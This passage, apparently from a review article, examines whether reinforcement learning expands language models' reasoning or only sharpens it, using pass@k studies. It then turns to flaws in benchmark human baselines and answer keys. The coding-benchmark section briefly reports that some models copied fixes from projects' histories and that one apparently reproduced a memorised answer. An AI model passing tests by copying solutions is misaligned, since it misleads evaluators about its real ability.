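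A lower squared error doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because voting lowers accuracy on questions where the most common answer is wrong. On the second question, removing the variance lowers the squared error by 19%, but voting also discards the 10% of answers that were right. Averaging may also be impossible when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

### Guidance in image models

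Image generators have a counterpart to low temperature, called guidance. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, explains the method as a change to the probability of an image $x$ given a caption $y$:

$$p_\gamma(x\mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y\mid x)^\gamma.$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the image is overall and $p(y\mid x)$ is how well the caption fits it. At $\gamma = 1$ the model samples normally. Suppose two kinds of image are equally common, and $p(y\mid x)$ is 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The model then produces the first kind 75% of the time at $\gamma = 1$ and 96% of the time at $\gamma = 3$.

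In the usual version, developers hide the caption from the model for 10% to 20% of its training, so it learns to work with or without one. At each step of making a picture, the software computes one prediction with the caption and one without, then moves further in the direction that the caption shifts the prediction. This takes two predictions per step but no extra model.

Guided images match their captions much better and generally look better, but they are much more alike. The training data pairs many images with loose or partial captions, and guidance favours images that fit their captions unusually well. Guided images can therefore look better than a typical training example without any new skill in the weights. In the formula, guidance only changes how often each image appears and can't produce one that the model would never make. Real systems only approximate the formula, as Dieleman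 acknowledged in a correction, because they apply guidance to the noisy intermediate images.

Dieleman wrote in 2022 that raising the probability of the whole image to a power, as power sampling does with text, gave terrible results. Karan and Du cite later work in which versions of the idea helped diffusion models, particularly in designing proteins. Sharpening therefore improves quality only if the part of the distribution being sharpened correlates with quality, as the fit to the caption does for captioned images.

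### Where the knowledge in the weights came from

These experiments all compare a model with itself. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 300 attempts and a verifier picks out the correct solution. That solution may have appeared in the training data, combined two techniques that different people had published, or used a method that nobody had written down. The sampling results would look the same in all three cases, but only the last two could let the model outperform every individual it learned from.

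Standard tests can't tell these cases apart either, because they come with answers that somebody already knew. To do so, researchers would have to control what the training data contained, as Abreu and colleagues did with their simulated experts, or run large searches on problems that no human has solved.

Failing to improve answers by changing the sampling doesn't settle the matter either, because a model's weights can hold knowledge that no change in sampling brings out. For example, Jiao and colleagues had to retrain the last layer of their chess network before it played the best move in weak players' positions.

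## Comparisons before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, unlike changes to how answers are sampled. The model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. Developers used this method to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which do much better than base models at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or mostly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

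### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each training problem comes with an automatic check, such as a known final answer or a set of software tests. The model writes several solutions to the problem, and a program gives solution $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. A common version called GRPO then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

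$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative $A_i$. If two of eight solutions are right, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each right solution and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The reward arrives only at the end of a solution, so the model gets no direct information about which steps helped. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this difficulty through many training methods.

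If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance is less than 0.1%. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve occasionally, though what it learns might carry over to harder ones.

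To find out whether training adds ability or only sharpens what the base model can already do, researchers compare pass@k before and after training. Pass@1 rises in both cases, but coverage at large $k$ rises only if training adds ability. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, and a trained version always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 has risen from 2% to 60%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99% of the problems at least once, while the trained version still solves only 60%.

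### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used six sets of mathematics problems and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming problems and questions about images.

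The team also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the training set. Between steps 300 and 450, pass@1 rose by 9 points on the training problems and by 1 point on new ones, so the model was probably overfitting. Overfitting can't fully explain the fall in coverage, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

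The base model could usually solve the problems that the trained model solved. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. On a batch of about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before training and 20 after, and it had already solved all but one of those 20 before training.

Coverage didn't always fall, however. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six methods scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. Overall, these runs showed no clear change in coverage.

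Where coverage fell after reinforcement learning, less varied answers explain only part of the drop. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's improved its coverage slightly, but it still covered less than the base model.

The test can detect an expansion when there is one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than the base model at every number of attempts. This training, called distillation, had given the model ways of solving problems that reinforcement learning had not.

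Yue and colleagues make a further claim, that the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base models. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own solutions. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a few very unlikely choices. For example, if the base model gives 40 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1% each and the rest probabilities near 100%, the perplexity is only about 1.2, yet the model would generate that exact text about once in $10^{80}$ attempts. The base model may still reach the same answer another way, so coverage is better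 evidence than perplexity.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, checked individual problems instead of whole curves. They found 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly at temperature zero before reinforcement learning but correctly afterward. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

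| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved each of the 29 problems at least once in 64 attempts, so none was a new capability by that measure. But these problems weren't hard for the base model, which got them right almost one time in four, so the result is little evidence about problems it almost never solves. The sample is also small. If a tenth of all such problems were out of the base model's reach, a random sample of 29 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

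### Longer training

Some of the gain at one attempt may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Du and colleagues trained a different small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a grader that accepted answers only inside required tags. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of answers with the tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Under a grader that ignored the tags, accuracy changed much less.

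The researchers got the same improvement without training. They found the features of the model's internal activity that training had strengthened most, which mainly concerned formatting. Adding these features to the base model as it generated text raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%.

When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest genuine gain in reasoning. Formatting can't explain the gain, but it was measured with one attempt per problem, so it could still be noise reduction.

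Mingjie Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for long training in *ProRL* (2025), whose title states that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models. Du and colleagues cite it as one of two papers that argue against the view that training only sharpens. More steps can't be enough by themselves, because coverage in the Qwen2.5-7B run fell as training went on. Du and colleagues suggest that the model also needs room to improve on the task.

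### Learning to combine skills

In theory, training could add ability by teaching a model to combine things it can already do separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented operations on strings of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles every letter, a model that has learned each operation can turn "cab" into "bac", or "bac" into "bbaacc". The test is whether it can apply $f$ and then $g$ to turn "cab" into "bbaacc".

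After reinforcement learning on some combinations of operations, the model could handle pairs it had never seen together and chains of more than two operations. The skill carried over to a second task on which the model had learned only the single steps. Training the model to predict the text of the same data produced none of these results. As the number of attempts increased, the trained model's lead in pass@k shrank on easy problems but grew on difficult ones, according to a comment posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

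*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar experiment with even tighter control. The researchers trained a model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had learned from. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Training the model on its own correct solutions helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

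*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one, but usually failed when a problem required combining two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new strategy.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in the training data. *OMEGA* deliberately left problems that combined two skills out of training, while Yuan and colleagues trained on such problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

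*Select and Improve* (2026) finds that the gains from reinforcement learning can depend on the model's earlier training. Its problems chain several calculations, each using the previous result. When the model had already been trained on worked examples with two calculations, reinforcement learning greatly improved its results on problems with three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, and the difference remains unexplained.

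Larger models also benefit from practice on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested models on chains of three. The table shows the models' average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained with chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
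| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Training on two-part problems clearly raised average accuracy on three-part ones. But we can't tell from an average whether the models solved problems they couldn't solve before or made fewer mistakes between the parts.

The order in which models learn skills is further evidence. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and sorts solutions by the shape of the calculation. Models learned balanced shapes such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before long nested ones, and had lasting trouble with those nested to the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$. They also learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and to use shapes that were not in the training data. Pass@k measures only whether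 answers are correct, so it would miss this pattern.

### Agents that search for information

An agent is a model that acts in several rounds, for example by searching documents and reading the results. To find the nationality of a film's director, it must look up who directed the film and then look up that person. If each attempt allows only one search, it can't do both, however many fresh attempts it gets.

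Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use up to $T$ rounds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching. They made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds for the two problem types that allowed searching.

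| 100 problems of each type | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last type, the trained model did slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% versus 36.3%), but it pulled ahead after about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Sharpening would produce the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

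The evidence for this is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed problems would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. The training included no mathematics, yet the mathematics row still has three problems on each side, which shows how easily problems change sides. If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it would still fail 64 times in a row 27% of the time.

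Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation gives stronger evidence. The same model, trained to copy expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the dependent-search problems. Nine problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. The model trained by imitation also tried fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per problem compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

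Zhai and colleagues think reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, and mainly improved how the model used what it found. If so, the new answers came from those existing strategies, and they count as an expansion only if we limit the comparison to answers reachable in 64 attempts.

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports larger gains on longer searches. The researchers trained an open-weight model, GLM 4.5 Air, to write reports from biomedical abstracts, and measured the best score among up to 16 attempts. After each of three rounds of training, that score was higher for every number of attempts. After the third round, the trained model's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16.

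The team also trained the model on questions that required narrowing down many documents to one answer. Of the questions that the original model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. The researchers had left those questions out of training, so the model hadn't practised them.

But a model that solves a question 5% of the time fails 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time. Running the original model again would therefore also have moved some questions out of the "unsolved" group.

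The agent has to summarise its search history when it gets too long. Having one model search and the other write the summaries gives a better idea of what improved. Accuracy rose from 44% to 54% when the original model searched and the trained model wrote the summaries, but only to 46% when the roles were reversed. Much of the gain on these questions therefore came from keeping the right information during a long search.

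Training agents doesn't always raise coverage. In Milletarì and Kundu's office tasks, described in the first section, the trained model's lead had almost disappeared by 20 attempts.

### Why the results differ

| Task | Starting model | Most attempts | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5 and Llama, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 1,024 | Usually level or lower |
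| 29 newly solved school problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | Nothing new |
| Searches that depend on each other | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64 | 4 points higher |
| Biomedical reports | GLM 4.5 Air | 16 | Higher |

Some benchmarks leave little room for coverage to rise. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that existing base models, given 1,024 attempts at each problem, already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and the 2024 competition problems. A training method that added ability would barely raise coverage on these problems, so they propose a harder benchmark.

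Reinforcement learning has more room to produce new capabilities in tasks with many dependent steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now regularly complete a task that the base model would be very unlikely to complete in any practical number of attempts. That may be why the clearest increases in capability come from tasks that involve chains of operations or long searches.

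The starting model matters because training needs some successes to learn from, and in *Select and Improve* it also needed earlier examples of combining. Training length matters because formatting improves first. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. No study here varied the task, the starting model and the training length independently, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

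### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to recreate the effects of training while the base model generated its answers. (They are a different team from the one behind the chess experiments.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, measured over 16 attempts at each problem.

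They first tried power sampling, which favours whole answers that the base model considers likely. On the easier MATH-500, it raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, but training had raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, scoring 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 ones, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for the base model at temperature zero.

The team then ran both models together. At each step, the software compared each model's most likely token. If the two differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model.

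| Method | pass@1 | Share of the training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same opening, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's top choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain on MATH-500 for three model pairs, including a Llama pair.

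The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and so did every solution by the combined system. One possible reason this opening helps is that it steers the base model towards the kind of training text that contains long, careful solutions, which would be a form of skill selection. The exact 35% is uncertain, however, because the opening added only 3.2 points, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

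The later choices added another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution and the base model about 0.3 times, so the team inserted the word automatically at likely places, but accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions by the combined system, about three quarters of the borrowed choices were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were "Wait" or similar words.

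Pure sharpening doesn't fit these results well. Wherever the system borrowed a token, the base model's most likely token was different, so lowering the temperature would have made the better choice rarer. Using the base model's most likely tokens at those points recovered much less of the gain. Power sampling can in principle favour a token that looks unlikely at first, but it failed here too. However, 22.4% of its solutions ended without an answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling, so a better sampler or a limit above 8,192 tokens might recover more.

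Training seems to have made the model better at choosing which of several plausible continuations to take, and when. These choices make up only 4% of the text, but that is still about 250 choices in a typical 6,200-token solution. Wholly new reasoning is another explanation that doesn't fit well, because the base model wrote 96% of the text and, by itself, solved as many problems as the trained model when both had 256 attempts.

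A larger run, with up to 512 attempts per problem, compared coverage.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model was still over 8 points at 64 attempts and disappeared only at 256. A study that stopped at 16 or 64 attempts, as the agent studies did, would have concluded that training had expanded coverage.

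The combined system solved more problems at 256 attempts than the trained model, by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar, but the 95% interval for that lead just includes zero. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole solution, with a 92% chance of picking the trained one, solved only 61.5% of problems. So some of the trained model's choices are useful in solutions it would rarely write by itself, and the share of problems it solves alone understates what it learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created lines of reasoning the base model could never produce.

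### Objections to pass@k

The debate depends on pass@k at large $k$, which is unreliable when answers are short. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts and 64% with 1,024. A model whose answers vary more also gets more lucky guesses. In 16 attempts at a problem, the untrained Qwen3-4B gave an average of 9.4 different answers, the trained model 8.0 and the combined system 8.8. Luck may therefore account for some of the base model's recovery at large $k$ and some of the combined system's lead over the trained model.

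To limit guessing on the 2024 AIME problems, Yue and colleagues removed those that the base model sometimes got right when asked to answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much the same. Programming problems guard better against guessing, since a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess, and the base models caught up there too. Dragoi and colleagues' measure counts only problems that a model solves in at least a stated share of attempts, which excludes lucky guesses but also rare genuine solutions.

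A model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Suppose a base model gets a problem right 4% of the time, but its reasoning is valid in only a quarter of those cases. In 64 attempts, it has a 93% chance of at least one right answer and a 47% chance of at least one valid solution. If training makes it give valid solutions most of the time, ordinary pass@64 hardly changes and the chance of at least one valid solution in 64 attempts roughly doubles.

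The solution is to count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, which usually requires people to read the reasoning. Yue and colleagues did this for the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%.

| Problems | Base model: solved with valid reasoning at least once | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
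| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Questions about images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These checks suggest that most of the base models' rare successes are real, but the checks cover few problems and people can miss mistakes. One solution that the paper prints as a correct example contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel, so the final answer is right. The method was sound, but a strict grader would have rejected the solution.

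A third objection is that a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. If the software samples from the full probabilities, every model's set contains all problems whose answers fit within the length limit, so training could never expand it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed with an "astronomically large k", where k is the number of attempts, but answer that their base models needed only 128 to 1,024. Stating a limit on attempts keeps the question meaningful, but the answer still depends on the sampling settings, because many experiments, including theirs, exclude the least likely tokens at each step.

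Contaminated benchmarks also limit what these comparisons can show. If a base model's original training data included a competition problem and its solution, the model may reproduce the solution once in a few hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning could then make it do so reliably. The comparison would correctly show sharpening, but it wouldn't show how training affects unfamiliar problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their reinforcement learning data, but they couldn't remove them from Qwen3's original training data.

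Invented tasks avoid this, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues used made-up string operations. Researchers who train a model from scratch on symbol-rewriting rules can also inspect everything the model has seen. These controlled experiments give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills, but their tasks are much simpler than real mathematics or research, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

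### Frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far behind the strongest systems. Yue and colleagues came closest to testing a frontier model in a preliminary experiment on Magistral Medium, a 2025 model that the French company Mistral trained purely by reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern as in the smaller models.

Commercial reasoning models are hard to use for this test because reinforcement learning is only one part of their training. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* points out that DeepSeek-R1 also learned from written solutions, so comparing it with its base model, DeepSeek-V3, would mix the two effects. The right comparison would be between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a weaker version of R1 that was trained from the base model with only reinforcement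 learning.

Outsiders can't run even that comparison on the best closed models, because their developers don't release the base models. It is therefore still unclear whether much longer training on a much wider range of tasks raises coverage at large $k$ for frontier systems. The mathematics studies can't settle this, because they mostly trained small models for hundreds or a few thousand steps on one kind of problem.

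## Benchmark scores and human baselines

Developers of closed models publish benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and its human baseline is the score that some group of people got on it. A model can beat the baseline without doing anything a careful person couldn't, because the baseline depends on who took the test, under what conditions, and where the answer key came from.

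### How the people were tested

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that gave one and 305 that didn't. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human score, another 28 gave a score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit.

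To find out how much such details matter, they tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, each cut down to two possible answers. In the hardest condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and their accuracy was 67%. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and their accuracy was 81%. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

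Even 81% is probably less than careful people could achieve. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants couldn't zoom in. Three benchmarks made up only 30% of the questions but 76% of the cases where strong models were right and most people were wrong, and many of their questions depend on small details. On V\*, one of the three, people scored 61%, compared with 99% in the benchmark's original report. The best model scored 93.5% overall, but part of its lead over people may come from the limits on what participants could see.

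*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems in earlier tests. The best systems had scored above the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. On most of the tasks, the human score came from only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. Workers on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

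On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. People answered only 100 questions, so their score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap could easily come from which questions they happened to get.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a model beat experts or hurried crowdworkers.

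### One team or all of them

Even when skilled people have plenty of time, the human baseline depends on how the testers combine their scores. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that the research organisation Epoch AI held at MIT for about forty strong mathematics students and specialists. Eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics.

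The average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. The eight teams solved 35% between them, including every problem that o4-mini solved, so the model showed no new capability compared with the teams as a group. It met Cunningham's weak standard by doing better than a typical team, but it did not meet the super-strong one.

Neither human score is an ideal comparison. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives people eight attempts to the model's one. The average may understate what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimates human performance on these problems at between 20% and 30%, which is roughly the same as the model's. More time might also have raised the human scores. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered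 a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

### Answer keys made from opinions

On some tests, the official answer is the one most people gave. Suppose 80% of people give the same label to each online comment in a test, and the answer key uses that label. A person picked at random then scores 80% on average, while a model that always gives the most popular label scores 100%. The model can beat the typical person by 20 points just by predicting what most people would say.

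For some questions, the only sensible answer key is the average person's answer. Cunningham argues that a sentence means roughly what the average person takes it to mean, so no model could understand it better than people collectively do. If a model outscores people on such a test, either it is more consistent than they are, or the people are amateurs and the key comes from experts.

SQuAD1.1, a reading test in which people mark the answer in a passage, shows how disagreement can lower a human baseline. It scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, so someone who marked "in 1912" could lose a point because the others had marked "1912". It also advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. The best systems beat this baseline by 8.3 points. The next version, SQuAD2.0, used the workers' majority vote as the human answer, and the lead was 4.1 points, though the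 test had changed in other ways too.

An answer key made from people's opinions also penalizes a model for being right when most people are wrong. A model can get full marks on such a test through noise reduction alone, and can lose marks because of a new capability.

### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key limit the score that correct answers can earn. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, someone who answers everything correctly scores about 90%. Declerck and colleagues found several such mistakes in SuperGLUE. One passage said that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marked it as bad for washing your hair. Another question had "Mass of the object" as a correct answer and "The object's mass" as an incorrect one. A careful reader will lose points on these questions, but a model may gain some by learning accidental patterns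 that the training and test questions share.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. It confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 (some only in the accompanying explanation), and left the other 689 unresolved. One faulty question concerned a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. When both are the same model, it should in theory accept exactly 100% of the draft, but the answer key put the figure below 100%.

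The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 33% to 43%, and other models gained similar amounts. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. These figures imply that about a quarter of the questions in the comparison had a flaw that could affect the score. However, Zhai and colleagues used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but some of the corrected answers may still be biased towards those that models tend to give.

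A faulty benchmark can also push scores up. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that a fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

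GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a feature that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced it. The model had probably seen the answer in training, so this success shows neither noise reduction nor better programming.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If so, only about 70% are sound, and at least about 10 points of an 80.3% score must come from broken problems.

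That is possible because some tests reject correct fixes and others accept incomplete ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

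### Two models that both score 60%

Suppose two models take a valid test of 100 questions. Model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Model B always answers the same 60 questions correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Questions right in both of two runs | 36% | 60% |
| Questions right in at least one of two runs | 84% | 60% |
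| Majority vote over very many runs | 100% | 60% |
| Standard error from rerunning the same questions | 4.9 points | 0 |
| Standard error from the choice of questions | 0 | 4.9 points |

All of model A's error is noise, and all of model B's is bias. If careful people score 75%, model A can pass them by voting over its own answers, while model B has to learn something to do so. Wang's formula gives both models the same margin of error for a single run, but a second run usually distinguishes them.

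Real models fall between the two. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight in total, so four problems were the same both times. A model with an equal chance on every problem would repeat fewer than one on average, and a model like B would repeat all six. (The two runs used different software, which may explain some of the difference.)

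Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the easier FrontierMath problems in one attempt and 46% in at least one of 32 attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. As with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition problems, success was very uneven, with more than half of the problems still unsolved after 32 attempts.

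Comparing two models question by question also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two models score about 50%, their overall scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing their answers to the same problems, averaged over many runs, lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The same method would help with human baselines, but only if the testers published people's answers to each question.

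But a model can beat most people on single questions without having a new capability. Kang and colleagues found that every one of their 20 models, including the weakest, correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong. Each question had only two options, so a model that guessed would be right on about half of the questions that most people missed.

### Average and best ideas

Creative tasks have no answer key, so people usually rate the results. In a 2023 study that Cunningham describes, Koivisto and Grassini asked GPT-4 and people recruited online for original uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle, then had other people rate the ideas. GPT-4's ideas scored about one standard deviation above the human average, but its lead was smaller when only each participant's best idea counted.

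GPT-4's average isn't high enough to beat the best people. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, about one human score in six would be higher. The participants also received only £2 for 13 minutes' work, so they may not have tried their hardest.

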